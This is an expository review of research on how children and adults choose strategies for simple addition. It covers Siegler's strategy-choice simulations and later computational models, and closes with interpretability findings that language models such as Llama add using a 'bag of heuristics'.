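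In *Sex Differences in Mental Strategies for Single-Digit Addition in the First Years*, Sunde, Sunde and Sayers also found, from 260 interviews with 147 Danish pupils, that counting declined. But some children who count well keep counting. More than 30% of the third and fourth graders in the Melbourne study often used the min strategy accurately, yet often gave wrong answers when they had to rely on memory. Repeatedly counting to the right answer evidently does not always teach a child to recall it.

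### Recalling well and recalling often

A child might start to rely on memory because she has become good at remembering sums, or she might become good at remembering them because she keeps relying on memory. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to follow the same children for years and measure separately how often each child chooses retrieval and how well it works for her.

Bailey, Littlefield and Geary (2012), in *The Co-Development of Skill at and Preference for Use of Retrieval-Based Processes*, did this with 311 children from first to sixth grade. *Adolescents' Functional Numeracy Is Predicted by Their School Entry Number System Knowledge* describes a task suited to such research. Children solve 14 sums of two different numbers from 2 to 9, and six harder ones such as 16+7. They may use any method except pencil and paper. From second grade on, they speak their answers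 into a microphone that records how long they took.

Skill at retrieval seems to come before a preference for it. In Bailey and colleagues' study, children who recalled answers accurately in first grade tended to prefer retrieval in second grade. In later grades, children who chose retrieval more often were faster and more accurate at it in the next grade, and children who were better at it later chose it more often. This doesn't prove that skill causes preference or the reverse, since parents who drill their children on sums might increase both.

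Differences between boys and girls fit the idea that preference can also build skill. In a HealthDay report on the research, Dallas (2012) writes that boys often relied on memory when they started school and may have made more mistakes than girls as a result, but later surpassed them. Bailey suggested that the boys were more willing to risk a wrong answer, which amounts to a lower confidence criterion. If so, they would have had more practice at recalling answers.

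### Gradual and abrupt change

The mix can change a great deal within one school year. Lindberg and colleagues cite Lemaire and Siegler's (1995) study of multiplication, in which children at the start of second grade recalled the answers to 38% of problems, counted for 30%, and said "I don't know" to the rest. By the end of the year they recalled the answers to 92%. These figures cover only the start and end of the year, so they don't show whether the change was steady or happened within a few weeks.

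Martha Alibali looked more closely at individual children in *How Children Change Their Minds* (1999). They were learning to solve equations such as 3+4+5 = 3+□, where many beginners add up all the numbers. Alibali found that children could change strategies gradually or abruptly.

Abrupt change sounds like evidence for the staircase and against overlapping waves. But a child can change suddenly without ever having used only one strategy. Statistical versions of the overlapping-waves model make this clear because they treat the overlap between strategies and the speed of development as separate things. One way to build such a model is to rank the strategies from least to most advanced and give the child a level of development, $\theta$, which can change over time. The probability that she uses strategy $k$ or a more advanced one is

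$$P(\text{strategy } k \text{ or higher}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

where $b_k$ is the level at which this probability reaches one half, and $a$ determines how sharply one strategy gives way to the next.

Suppose there are three strategies: counting-all, the min strategy ($b=2$) and retrieval ($b=4$). A child at level 3 is halfway between the two thresholds. If $a$ is 1, she uses counting-all on 27% of problems, the min strategy on 46% and retrieval on 27%. If $a$ is 10, she uses the min strategy on more than 99.9% of them. Increasing $a$ therefore changes the pattern from waves to a staircase.

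Now suppose that $a$ is 1 and the child's level jumps from 2 to 5 in a single week. Retrieval rises abruptly, from 12% of problems to 73%, but she uses all three strategies both before and after the jump. The rise of the min strategy after Siegler and Jenkins's first challenge problems looks similar, since it was sudden but children kept using other ways of counting. Siegler and Jenkins's figures are averages over several children, though.

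Researchers can fit this model to repeated observations of children to estimate the overlap and the speed of change separately. The estimates depend on ranking the strategies correctly, and the right order is not always obvious. For instance, counting on from the first number did not come before the min strategy in Siegler and Jenkins's study, although it looks like a step towards that strategy.

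### More methods for bigger sums

Children cannot come to rely on memory in the same way for two-digit addition, because there are 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, compared with 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Brun reports a study of 33 third graders and 33 fifth graders in the south of France. Each child solved 96 two-digit sums and explained each answer. Both grades used the same nine strategies, which earlier research had also found in adults. The table gives the three most common.

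| Strategy | Working for 12+46 | Third graders | Fifth graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units first, then tens | 2+6=8, then 10+40=50 | 83% | 46% |
| Tens first, then units | 10+40=50, then 2+6=8 | 8% | 31% |
| Retrieval | "58", straight from memory | 5% | 13% |
| Six others | for example, 20+46=66, then 66−8 | 4% | 11% |

Third graders each used 1.9 strategies on average, and fifth graders each used 3.1. Variety therefore grew with age, whereas on single-digit sums older children tend to settle on fewer methods. The younger children may have varied less because French schools teach the units-first method in first and second grade. Familiarity with small sums also seems to help children use more strategies, since differences in how quickly they solved single-digit sums accounted for 44% of the link between age and the number of strategies. The researchers suggest that children who find small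 sums easy have more attention left for choosing among methods.

Not every child mixed strategies, though. Eleven of the third graders and two of the fifth graders used a single strategy for all 96 sums. The total of nine also depends on how finely researchers divide the methods. The two most common strategies break up the numbers the same way and differ only in whether the tens or the units come first. Together they cover 91% of the third graders' sums and 77% of the fifth graders', so treating them as one strategy would make the children's methods look much less varied.

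Children used slightly fewer strategies on the harder sums, an average of 2.3 compared with 2.7 on the easier ones. On the harder sums, they also recalled fewer answers and relied more on breaking up both numbers.

### The case that adults still count

On the standard view, each time a child answers 3+2 she strengthens the link in memory between the problem and its answer, until recalling the answer becomes quicker than counting. Yet adults take longer to answer 4+3 than 2+1, although the two should take about the same time if adults recall both answers. Psychologists call this difference the problem-size effect. When Barrouillet and Thevenot had adults add numbers from 1 to 4, they took about 20 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the total.

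Barrouillet and Thevenot took this as a possible sign of fast counting, but they had not asked the adults how they added. Occasional slow counting might have produced the effect, as Groen and Parkman had suggested for their own adults. Barrouillet and Thevenot's study also had no larger numbers for comparison.

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, tried to close both gaps. They gave 90 students in Geneva all 81 single-digit sums six times each. A week later, the students went through the sums once more and said how they had solved each one. The questions were left until then so that they could not affect the timed answers.

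They then focused on 51 students who said they had recalled the answer to every sum of two different numbers up to 4, and to nearly all other sums with totals up to 10. If these students really recalled the answers, larger numbers should not have slowed them down in a way that looked like counting, but for some sums they did.

| Type of sum | Example | Extra time per unit of the total |
|---|---|---|
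| Two different numbers, both up to 4 | 3+2 | 47 ms |
| Ties up to 5+5 | 4+4 | 8 ms |
| 1 and a number from 5 to 9 | 7+1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 with a number above 4 | 3+6 | −5 ms (no reliable effect) |

At 47 milliseconds a step, a person would take 21 steps a second. The first graders in Groen and Parkman's study took almost nine times as long to count each step.

Uittenhove and colleagues propose that the mind does this by matching small sets of items to the number sequence. For 3+2, it represents the 3 as three items and pairs them with "one, two, three". It then represents the 2 as two items and pairs them with "four, five". The last number is the answer. A person can hold only about four items in the focus of attention, which would explain why the effect stops at 4. The process is so quick that the person notices only the result and reports having remembered it.

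Differences in the students' working memory provide some support for the idea that they solved the very small sums in steps. Students with less capacity showed a steeper rise in times on these sums, as one would expect if each step took them slightly longer. The other kinds of sums did not show this relationship.

### Chen and Campbell's objections

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, reexamined the same results and argued that there is no boundary at 4. Leaving out sums that involve 1, they found that times rose in an almost perfectly straight line from a total of five to a total of eight. That range includes 2+5, 2+6 and 3+5, which all include a number above 4. Times then fell for totals of nine and ten. They point out that people know the pairs that make ten unusually well, and that sums making nine might benefit from being close to them.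 If so, the table's last row is flat because it combines a continuing rise with a later drop.

The counting theory also predicts that sums with the same total take equally long. The 51 students took 795 milliseconds on average to add 1 and 4, but 843 to add 2 and 3. Chen and Campbell also find it odd that adults would have automated counting out both numbers, since children usually replace that method with the min strategy.

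Chen and Campbell also object to the timing of the reports. Students had already answered 3+4 six times before they said how they had solved it, so they might have worked it out at first and remembered it only later. Their slow early answers would then have been counted as recalled. Siegler found the same averaging problem in children's solution times, and Chen and Campbell think a modest number of slow answers would be enough to cause it.

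Slow, worked-out answers may well have made the slope steeper, but a rough calculation suggests they probably did not create all of it. At 47 milliseconds per unit, the slope adds 188 milliseconds between a total of three and a total of seven. Over all 81 sums, the 51 students took about 500 milliseconds longer when they reported working out an answer than when they reported recalling it. If that gap also applied to the small sums, the share of worked-out answers would have to rise by 38 percentage points between 1+2 and 3+4 to produce the whole slope. That seems a lot for students who later said they had recalled every one of these answers, though a smaller rise could be enough if the worked-out answers were very slow.

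Chen and Campbell also show that retrieval alone can make response times rise with the total. In Campbell's computer model of memory, a problem such as 3+4 also activates similar facts such as 3+5, and these compete until one is retrieved. Larger numbers seem more alike than small ones (8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2), so competition grows with the total and recall takes longer. The model's times for the twelve very small sums correlated at 0.96 with the students' times. The model did not reproduce the extra speed of sums involving 1, which the counting theory doesn't explain either.

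Practice experiments are harder for the counting theory to explain. If people solve small sums by counting, practicing 4+3 should also make them faster at 3+2, because the procedure is the same. In several experiments, Campbell, Chen and their colleagues found no such benefit for ordinary small sums, even for sums of the form $n$+1. People did get faster when they repeated the same $n$+1 sum, so there was still room for improvement. Practice did carry over to new problems in alphabet arithmetic (B+5 = G), which people do solve by counting. A defender of the counting theory could explain these results by adding the assumption that adults have already practiced the steps between small numbers so much that a few more trials make no difference, and that repeating a sum speeds up something else, such as reading it.

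Chen and Campbell's own research suggests that people may differ in how they do small sums. Practicing 2×3 made Canadian adults slower to answer 2+3, as if the two facts competed in memory. It did not slow Chinese adults, and Campbell and colleagues suggested in 2013 that highly skilled adders might use fast procedures on small sums. Chen and Campbell now stress another possible explanation, that Chinese children learn multiplication and addition facts in different ways, so the two may not compete much in memory.

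### Whether the mixture ends in one method

Newer studies have not resolved the disagreement. Andras and Macizo found that the problem-size effect for ties such as 3+3 appeared in first grade but was gone by sixth, as expected if children switch from counting to recall. For other sums, the effect was present in both grades. They also argue that their results do not fit the Geneva group's proposal of one process for very small sums and another for slightly larger ones. However, such a difference could still appear between sixth grade and adulthood.

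*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two theories. Its simulated learner uses either counting or retrieval, whichever it predicts will be quicker. Practice strengthens the learner's memory for each answer but also speeds up each step of counting. The researchers compared the model with adults who spent three weeks learning alphabet arithmetic, and it reproduced the surprising finding that people memorize larger problems earlier than smaller ones. Retrieval soon becomes faster than a long count, but a count of one or two steps may become so quick that retrieval offers little advantage.

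The model also reproduced how the choice of practice problems affects people's strategies. Learners whose problems started from every second letter (A, C, E) relied more on retrieval than learners whose problems started from neighboring letters (A, B, C). The researchers attribute this to a difference in how much the two groups practiced moving from one letter to the next. At the end of learning, the model used both counting and retrieval, depending on the size and arrangement of the problems.

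If adults learn ordinary sums the way they learn alphabet arithmetic, they could still count to solve 3+2 while recalling the answer to 3+6, as the Geneva group proposes. But alphabet arithmetic may be a poor guide to ordinary addition, because in the experiments that Chen and Campbell cite, practice carried over to new problems in alphabet arithmetic but not in ordinary small sums.

Chen and Campbell's view implies that most adults end up using only retrieval for sums up to ten. On the Geneva group's view, an adult who says she remembered all the answers may still use a mix of methods, recalling 3+3 but counting for 3+2. There is much less dispute about single-digit sums above ten. Excluding ties, the Geneva students said they had recalled only 24% of the answers to these sums, and they mostly solved the others by decomposition, such as turning 9+3 into 10+2. Metcalfe (2010) similarly notes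 that Canadian university students use procedures for up to 40% of basic additions.

The mix may keep changing after university. In another paper titled *Cognitive Addition*, Geary and Wiley (1991) compared 60 young adults with 60 elderly ones on 40 simple sums. The elderly adults used a more mature mix of strategies but took longer overall. The two groups did not reliably differ in how fast they retrieved answers from memory. The elderly adults may have kept learning for decades, or their schools may have drilled them harder.

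## Computer models of how a child chooses a strategy

Young children tend to recall the answers to easy sums and count on harder ones, as if they judged the difficulty of each problem first. In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager published a computer simulation that behaves in much the same way without judging difficulty in advance. The program first searches its memory for an answer, then counts if the answer it finds is too weakly linked to the problem. Siegler and his colleagues later extended the simulation to choose among several strategies and discover new ones. In 2025, Shrager helped rebuild the original as a small neural network.

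### How the simulation recalls an answer

In the simulation, each problem has links of different strengths to several possible answers. The problem 5+3, for example, has links to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. Siegler calls these links a distribution of associations. He gives 2+1 as an example of a peaked distribution, in which the correct answer has most of the strength, and 3+5 as an example of a flat one, in which several answers share the strength.

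The program draws one answer at random, and each answer's chance of coming up is its share of the total strength:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{S(q,a)}{\sum_{b} S(q,b)}$$

where $S(q,a)$ is the strength of the link between problem $q$ and answer $a$. In Siegler's example, the link between 2+1 and 3 has a strength of 0.80, and all the links from 2+1 add up to 1.00. The program therefore draws 3 on 80% of attempts.

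It then compares the strength of the drawn answer with the confidence criterion, $c$. If $S(q,a) > c$, it gives that answer, and otherwise it counts. The chance that a single attempt at recall succeeds is therefore the combined share of all the answers that are strong enough:

$$P(\text{recall} \mid q) = \frac{\sum_{a:\,S(q,a)>c} S(q,a)}{\sum_{b} S(q,b)}$$

Finally, the program strengthens the link between the problem and the answer it gave, whether it counted or recalled that answer and whether the answer was right or wrong.

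In Hansen and colleagues' description of the recall step, the program instead sets a new random threshold each time, compares every link with it, and picks at random among the answers that pass. This makes little difference for a problem with one strong answer, but when the distribution is flat, a weak answer that barely passes is as likely to be picked as the strongest one. In both versions, chance can lead the program to count to solve 3+5 one day and recall the answer the next.

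### 3+5 before and after practice

An example with invented numbers shows how practice changes the program's behavior. Suppose the confidence criterion is 0.30, and each time the program gives an answer, the strength of that answer's link to the problem increases by 0.02. The program solves 3+5 twenty times, answering 8 sixteen times and 7 and 9 twice each.

| Answer | Strength before | Chance of being drawn | Strength after | Chance of being drawn |
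|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 7 | 0.15 | 25% | 0.19 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 33% | 0.52 | 52% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.14 | 14% |

Before practice, no answer reaches the criterion, so the program counts every time. After practice, it recalls 8 on 52% of trials. On the other 48%, it draws a wrong answer, rejects it as too weak, and counts.

The switch is abrupt for a single problem. If the program's first six answers are all correct, the sixth raises the link to 8 from 0.30 to 0.32. The share of trials on which it recalls the answer then jumps from zero to 44%. But problems pass the criterion at different times, so the share of recalled answers across all problems can rise gradually, as in Siegler's overlapping waves.

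The criterion also keeps the program from relying on weak memories. With a criterion of 0.12, it would have answered 7 from memory on a quarter of trials before practice, and each mistake would have strengthened the wrong link. So if boys start school with a lower criterion than girls, as Bailey suggested, they may have spent some of their extra recall practice on wrong answers.

The program has links to 7 and 9 as well as to 8. It draws one of them and then accepts or rejects it, and never combines them to produce an answer. It may count after failing to recall an answer, but it never blends recall with counting.

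### Why 9+1 and 5+5 attract different strategies

The 1984 program had a fixed order, with recall first and counting second. By 1988, Siegler had a more general version in which retrieval, the min strategy and counting from one compete, and in 1995 he and Christopher Shipley published a model of this kind. Each strategy has a strength that depends on how fast and accurate it has been, both on the problem at hand and on all problems so far. If $W_s(q)$ is the strength of strategy $s$ on problem $q$, the program chooses it with probability

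$$P(s \mid q) = \frac{W_s(q)}{\sum_{r} W_r(q)}$$

On a new problem, the program chooses a strategy using only each strategy's overall record. If it chooses retrieval and the recalled answer is too weak, it chooses again in the same way.

This rule keeps old strategies in use. If the min strategy has a strength of 3 and counting from one has a strength of 1, the program counts from one in a quarter of the trials where it uses either strategy. If it always chose the strongest strategy, it would never count from one.

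A new strategy has no track record, so the program would hardly ever choose it. Siegler therefore gave new strategies "novelty points", a temporary bonus that shrinks as the program gains experience with the strategy. He reasoned that people often enjoy using abilities they have just acquired. But in his study with Jenkins, most of the children who discovered the min strategy early hardly used it at first, so any such bonus must be small for real children.

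Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9+1 than on 5+5, where they more often count from one. The min strategy needs fewer counts on both problems, so that alone cannot explain the difference. In Siegler's simulation, the difference arises because each count is slower and more error-prone when a child starts from a number other than one. In the next table, which uses invented figures, each count takes 0.5 seconds with a 1% chance of error when counting from one, and 1.2 seconds with a 3% chance when counting on.

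| Problem | Strategy | Counts | Time | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9+1 | From one | 10 | 5.0 s | 10% |
| 9+1 | Min | 1 | 1.2 s | 3% |
| 5+5 | From one | 10 | 5.0 s | 10% |
| 5+5 | Min | 5 | 6.0 s | 14% |

The min strategy is better on 9+1 and worse on 5+5. In general, if the larger number is $n$ and the smaller is $m$, the min strategy is faster when

$$\frac{t_{\text{on}}}{t_{\text{one}}} < \frac{n+m}{m}$$

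where $t_{\text{on}}$ and $t_{\text{one}}$ are the times per count. The right-hand side is 10 for 9+1 but only 2 for 5+5. A child therefore saves time on 9+1 unless counting on is at least ten times as slow per count, but she loses time on 5+5 if it is more than twice as slow.

This explanation assumes that a child who counts from one counts up to the total only once. The full counting-all routine needs 20 counts for 5+5, which would take 10 seconds at the same speed, so the min strategy would be faster on both problems.

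The simulation learns which strategy suits which problem from its record of speed and accuracy, without a built-in rule for matching them. Like children, it comes to use the min strategy most when the smaller number is very small and the difference between the numbers is large. But the programmers built in the extra difficulty of counting on, based on earlier research with children. The simulation therefore shows that this difficulty and a simple record of results are enough to produce the pattern, but not that children keep such a record.

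### How accurate counting leads to its own disuse

In the simulation, counting correctly strengthens the link between a problem and its right answer. The program then chooses retrieval more and more often because it is the fastest strategy, so a program that counts more accurately stops counting sooner.

Inaccurate counting has the opposite effect. Suppose in the invented example the program answers 8 only ten times out of twenty, and 7 and 9 five times each. The link to 8 grows to 0.40 instead of 0.52, and the link to 7 grows to 0.25. Three more miscounts that give 7 would take its link past the criterion, and the program would start to give this wrong answer from memory.

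Siegler's program can recover from a bad start if its errors vary. In a simulation of multiplication, it got 8×9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end it was answering correctly 99% of the time. Its backup strategies produced 72 more often than any other answer, so the link between 8×9 and 72 eventually became the strongest.

Children's mistakes offer some evidence that a similar process happens in people. To work out 8×4, children often add up fours. They may add one four too few or too many, which gives 28 or 36, or make a mistake in the addition and get 33. Siegler reports that children make the same types of errors when they recall answers, and so do adults under time pressure.

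Memory could produce some of these errors without any earlier miscounting. The numbers 28 and 36 are the answers to 7×4 and 9×4, and Campbell's memory model, in which similar facts compete, would also predict these mix-ups. That explanation works less well for 33, which isn't the product of any two single-digit numbers.

Children who use backup strategies accurately when adding, subtracting or identifying words also tend to recall answers correctly. This fits the simulation, but children who are good at arithmetic might simply be good at both backup strategies and recall.

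If the simulation is right, teachers who forbid finger counting may slow the shift from counting to recall that they want. A child who is not allowed to count must give whatever answer she recalls, even if she only weakly associates it with the problem, and a wrong answer then becomes more likely the next time. In his 2003 review, Siegler describes interviews with teachers of first to third graders, most of whom disapproved of their students' using several strategies. One implied that almost every day of the school year she had told her most persistent finger-counter to stop.

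### Children who can recall the answer but count anyway

A child's criterion can also be so high that she counts when she could have recalled the answer. In the invented example, the link from 3+5 to 8 had a strength of 0.52 after practice. A child with the same link strength but a criterion of 0.60 would still count on every trial. She would need 21 correct answers from the start of practice to pass her criterion, while a child with a criterion of 0.30 would need six.

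In another 1988 study, Siegler sorted first graders into three groups by their strategy choices. The "good students" were fast and accurate and often recalled answers, while the "not-so-good students" were slower, made more mistakes and used less advanced strategies. The "perfectionists" were as accurate as the good students and had equally high IQ and achievement scores, but they recalled answers only to the easiest problems and solved the rest by counting.

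Siegler proposes that perfectionists know as much as good students but set a higher criterion. About half of the not-so-good students were diagnosed with a mathematical disability by fourth grade, while none of the perfectionists or good students were. If perfectionists had counted because their memories were poor, some of them would probably have had similar difficulties.

A more direct test is to stop people from counting. *Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* (2006) tested undergraduates both when they could choose any strategy and when they could only recall answers from memory. Some students recalled correct answers substantially more often when they had no choice. They evidently knew answers that they usually preferred not to rely on, as would happen if they had a high criterion. Another group recalled fewer correct answers under both conditions, so their difficulty was with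 recall. The groups did not differ in how long they took to search their memories.

The adult results support the idea of perfectionists but don't show that every child who counts accurately is one. Hopkins and Russo (2017), in *Does (Problem-Based) Practice Always Make Proficient?*, assessed 94 students in grades two to six at a Melbourne school. They classified 39 as accurate min-counters, who used the min strategy on 55% of problems and retrieval on 36%. When these students retrieved an answer, it was correct 97% of the time. Another 35, the "almost-proficient" group, used retrieval on 68% of problems.

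That accuracy could come from a high criterion, since a child who relies only on strong memories will rarely recall a wrong answer. But it could also arise because children tend to recall answers to easy problems.

Hopkins and Russo then randomly picked three students from each group and had them solve the same 36 problems every school day for 15 days. They predicted that the accurate min-counters would gain less from practice because they had a higher criterion. Two of the three almost-proficient students improved, recalling 0.7 and 1.4 more answers per session on average, while the third recalled fewer answers over time. None of the three min-counters reliably improved, although one turned out to make many counting errors and so did not belong in that group.

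These results do not show that a high criterion was responsible. On Siegler's account, each correct count should still strengthen a perfectionist's memory, so she should improve slowly, and 15 repetitions of each problem may be too few for the improvement to appear. But a child who counts out of habit might not improve either, as Hopkins and Russo acknowledge. Forbidding the children to count, as in the adult study, would help to distinguish these explanations, since a child with a high criterion should then recall many more correct answers.

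It is also doubtful that accurate min-counters are just older versions of Siegler's perfectionists. His perfectionists did as well in mathematics as the good students and continued to do well in later grades. Hopkins and Russo cite an earlier study of seventh graders in which about 35% of students still relied on accurate min-counting and had lower achievement than those who mostly recalled answers. A high criterion that is harmless at age six may become a disadvantage by twelve, or the two groups may count for different reasons.

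### Programs that discover new strategies

The early simulations could choose only among strategies their programmers had supplied. Shrager and Siegler addressed this in 1998 with *SCADS*, the Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation. It starts with counting-all and the ability to recall answers. As practice makes counting-all easier, the program uses the spare attention to look for wasted steps and propose changes. A filter then rejects any proposal that violates the requirements for addition in Siegler and Jenkins's "goal sketch".

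In 1997, Crowley, Shrager and Siegler proposed a model in which habit-like associations and deliberate reasoning about strategies compete for control. They argued that both were needed, because associations alone could not explain why children's new strategies are so constrained, and deliberate reasoning alone could not explain why children vary so much.

SCADS matches children in at least eight ways, according to Shrager and Siegler. For example, it discovers the same strategies in the same order, without first failing or using trial and error. It also uses a new strategy narrowly at first and more broadly after challenging problems. But Shrager and Siegler already knew most of these facts about children when they built SCADS, so the matches show that their explanation is workable, but not that it predicts anything new.

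Hansen and colleagues object that SCADS changes strategies much faster than children do and doesn't explain how a child would acquire the filter. Their own program has no filter. It can carry out counting-all and has a slight tendency to keep counting. At each step, it chooses one of five actions, such as raising a finger and saying the next number, or stating the last number as the answer. It learns which actions lead to a reward soonest. It made errors on 13.4% of trials, close to the 15% in Siegler and Jenkins's study, and like the children it made no conceptual mistakes.

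The program does not store the min strategy or any other counting strategy as a unit. Hansen and colleagues identified strategies afterwards from the sequence of actions on each trial. An apparent choice between whole methods could therefore be a series of smaller choices, although the program still takes one step at a time and follows a single path to its answer.

On 13% of trials, the program recalled the larger number and then continued with counting-all, a path that nobody has reported in children. Hansen and colleagues suggest that observers may have recorded such trials as ordinary counting-all. The test was also narrow, since the program handled only ten problems with totals up to five and learned what to do on each one separately.

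A more recent model builds strategies from simple operations. Giles, Perfors and Mollica, in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, use operations that young children can perform, such as counting a given number of steps and comparing two numbers, together with an "if, else" rule. The min strategy, for example, is "count on from the first number if it is larger, else count on from the second". The model assigns each possible strategy $h$ a probability given the data $D$ it has seen:

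$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,P(D \mid h)$$

The first factor, $P(h)$, is higher for strategies that use fewer operations. The second is higher for strategies that give accurate answers quickly.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each operation halves $P(h)$ and each extra count multiplies $P(D \mid h)$ by 0.9. Counting on from the first number uses one operation, while the min strategy uses four (two counts, a comparison and the "if, else" rule). The simpler strategy therefore starts out eight times as probable, and the min strategy has to save at least 20 counts to overtake it. The min strategy saves only one count on 2+3 but 21 on 2+23, so one challenge problem like 2+23 would be enough.

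The full model at first did not follow children's development. It started by counting on from the first number, because that strategy is simple, and then switched to the min strategy without ever using counting-all. Giles and colleagues therefore added a teaching phase, in which the model favors strategies that take about as long as the teacher's demonstration of counting-all. With this phase, the model learned counting-all first, then the shortcut-sum strategy, then counting on from the first number, and finally the min strategy. Their paper, *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development*, reports that the sequence is the same whether the model is under pressure to be fast or accurate.

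The third step, counting on from the first number, is a problem. Giles and colleagues modeled their practice problems on those of Siegler and Jenkins, but the children in that study did not take this step before they discovered the min strategy. Children may keep close to what their teachers showed them before they look for something faster, as in the model. But the model is a less convincing account of the order in which they discover strategies than Hansen and colleagues' program, which reaches the min strategy without this step.

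### A small neural network that counts on its fingers

The 1984 simulation stored the links between problems and answers in a table. Rahman and Shrager replaced the table with a neural network in their Small Math Model. It takes only the numbers 1 to 5 as inputs, which makes 25 addition problems. It also learns to count, so after "3, 4" it should produce 5. The network represents each number as a list of values that it adjusts during training, and it learns how much weight to give each of the two inputs when counting and when adding.

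For every problem, the network produces a probability for each possible answer. The program measures how uncertain these probabilities are by their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

$H$ is zero when one answer has all the probability and 2 when four answers are equally likely. When the uncertainty is too high on an addition problem, the model falls back on finger-counting, which uses the network's own ability to produce the next number. It then trains the network on the answer it reached by counting. Rahman and Shrager compare this to having a language model write out its reasoning and then training it to give the answer directly.

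The entropy rule measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible answers, whereas Siegler and Shrager's original criterion measures the strength of the answer drawn. Suppose a problem has a link to only one answer, and that link is very weak. The original program would always draw that answer but reject it. An entropy rule applied to the same links would accept it, because the only answer has 100% of the probability and the entropy is therefore zero.

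Rahman and Shrager trained the model for 50,000 cycles and varied when they introduced addition. Accuracy on addition stayed flat at first, then rose quickly while finger-counting climbed to a peak. After another short plateau, accuracy rose gradually to nearly 100%, and finger-counting fell to zero with several smaller peaks on the way. When addition started too early, finger-counting helped little because the network had not yet learned to count well, but further training soon made up for this.

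The network's changing answers to 3+4 resemble the flat and peaked distributions of the original theory. Early in training, its most likely answers were 3 and 4, which are in the problem, and 5, which follows 4 in counting. Miscounts also led it to give some probability to 6, 8 and 9. By the end of training, it gave almost all the probability to 7.

Not all of this behavior came from learning.

| What the model learned | What the programmers supplied |
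|---|---|
| Which number comes next when counting | The correct number whenever the model was unsure while counting |
| How to represent each number | The range of numbers, and a schedule from easier to harder problems |
| How much weight to give each input | The two addition strategies, recall and finger-counting |
| Which answer goes with each sum | The finger-counting routine |
| How well each strategy had worked | The rule for falling back on finger-counting |

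The program trained the network on correct sums and let it answer from memory once its confidence was high enough, so finger-counting was almost certain to decline eventually if training worked. The early rise is more informative, because if uncertainty alone decided when the model counted, finger-counting should have been most common at the start, when the network had not yet learned any sums. Rahman and Shrager attribute the rise to the model's growing confidence in finger-counting as its counting improved. The model tracks this confidence separately from its uncertainty about the answer.

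Rahman and Shrager's results show that a neural network can learn sums from its own counting, even when its early counts are unreliable. Their conclusion that the results validate the core mechanisms of Siegler's theory is too strong, because they built in the most important of those mechanisms and did not fit the model to measurements from children. With only one backup strategy, the model cannot yet reproduce the difference between 9+1 and 5+5. Rahman and Shrager plan to add more strategies and eventually have the model discover its own.

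## The bag of heuristics found in Llama and Pythia

The programmers of the Small Math Model gave it finger-counting, but a large language model must develop any method of adding while it learns to predict the next token in a text. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a method in four large language models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics."

### A phrase from a board game

A heuristic is a rule of thumb. The blog post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* applies the idea to neural networks in general. It quotes an older post by the researcher Rohin Shah, who thought that AI systems trained by trial and error looked like a "grab bag of heuristics".

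The phrase "bag of heuristics" became the name of a specific finding in July 2024, when jylin04 and three other researchers posted *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* on the AI Alignment Forum. They studied a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players capture each other's pieces, so the model has to compute who owns each piece to predict which moves are legal.

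The researchers found that the model seems to do this with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player puts a piece on square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule makes the model more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the model has only such rules, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a short general algorithm.

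Othello suits this approach because only 1,036 arrangements of pieces make a move legal, and a model can learn a rule for most of them. Nikankin and colleagues considered arithmetic a harder test because no heuristic is likely to work for every sum. Their paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The heuristics in the two studies also differ in kind. The rule about A4 can be false, while a rule such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" may be true of a sum but still leave 31 possible answers.

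### Which parts of the model do the sum

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 - 68 =", and used one of the four basic operations on whole numbers from 0 to 300. They left out prompts whose answer was negative or took more than one token. For division they counted only the whole part of the answer, so 45÷4 is 11.

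They searched for the circuit by activation patching, for instance by inserting a component's activity on "21 + 17 =" while the model worked on "226 - 68 =". They scored the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ is the right answer (158), $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt (38), and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching lowers the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 5%. The two ratios are then 5 and 2, and the effect is 2.5. If patching changed nothing, both ratios would be 1 and the effect would be zero.

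Only a few of the attention heads in Llama3-8B matter for arithmetic. Six are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs twenty. Three heads serve all four operations: one copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Before this copying, the first MLP layer adds details about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.

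To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average activity and measured how well the model still did. Their measure, faithfulness, is

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(c)$ is its value when only the circuit works normally, $NL(M)$ its value for the whole model, and $NL(\emptyset)$ its value when every component is fixed at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication.

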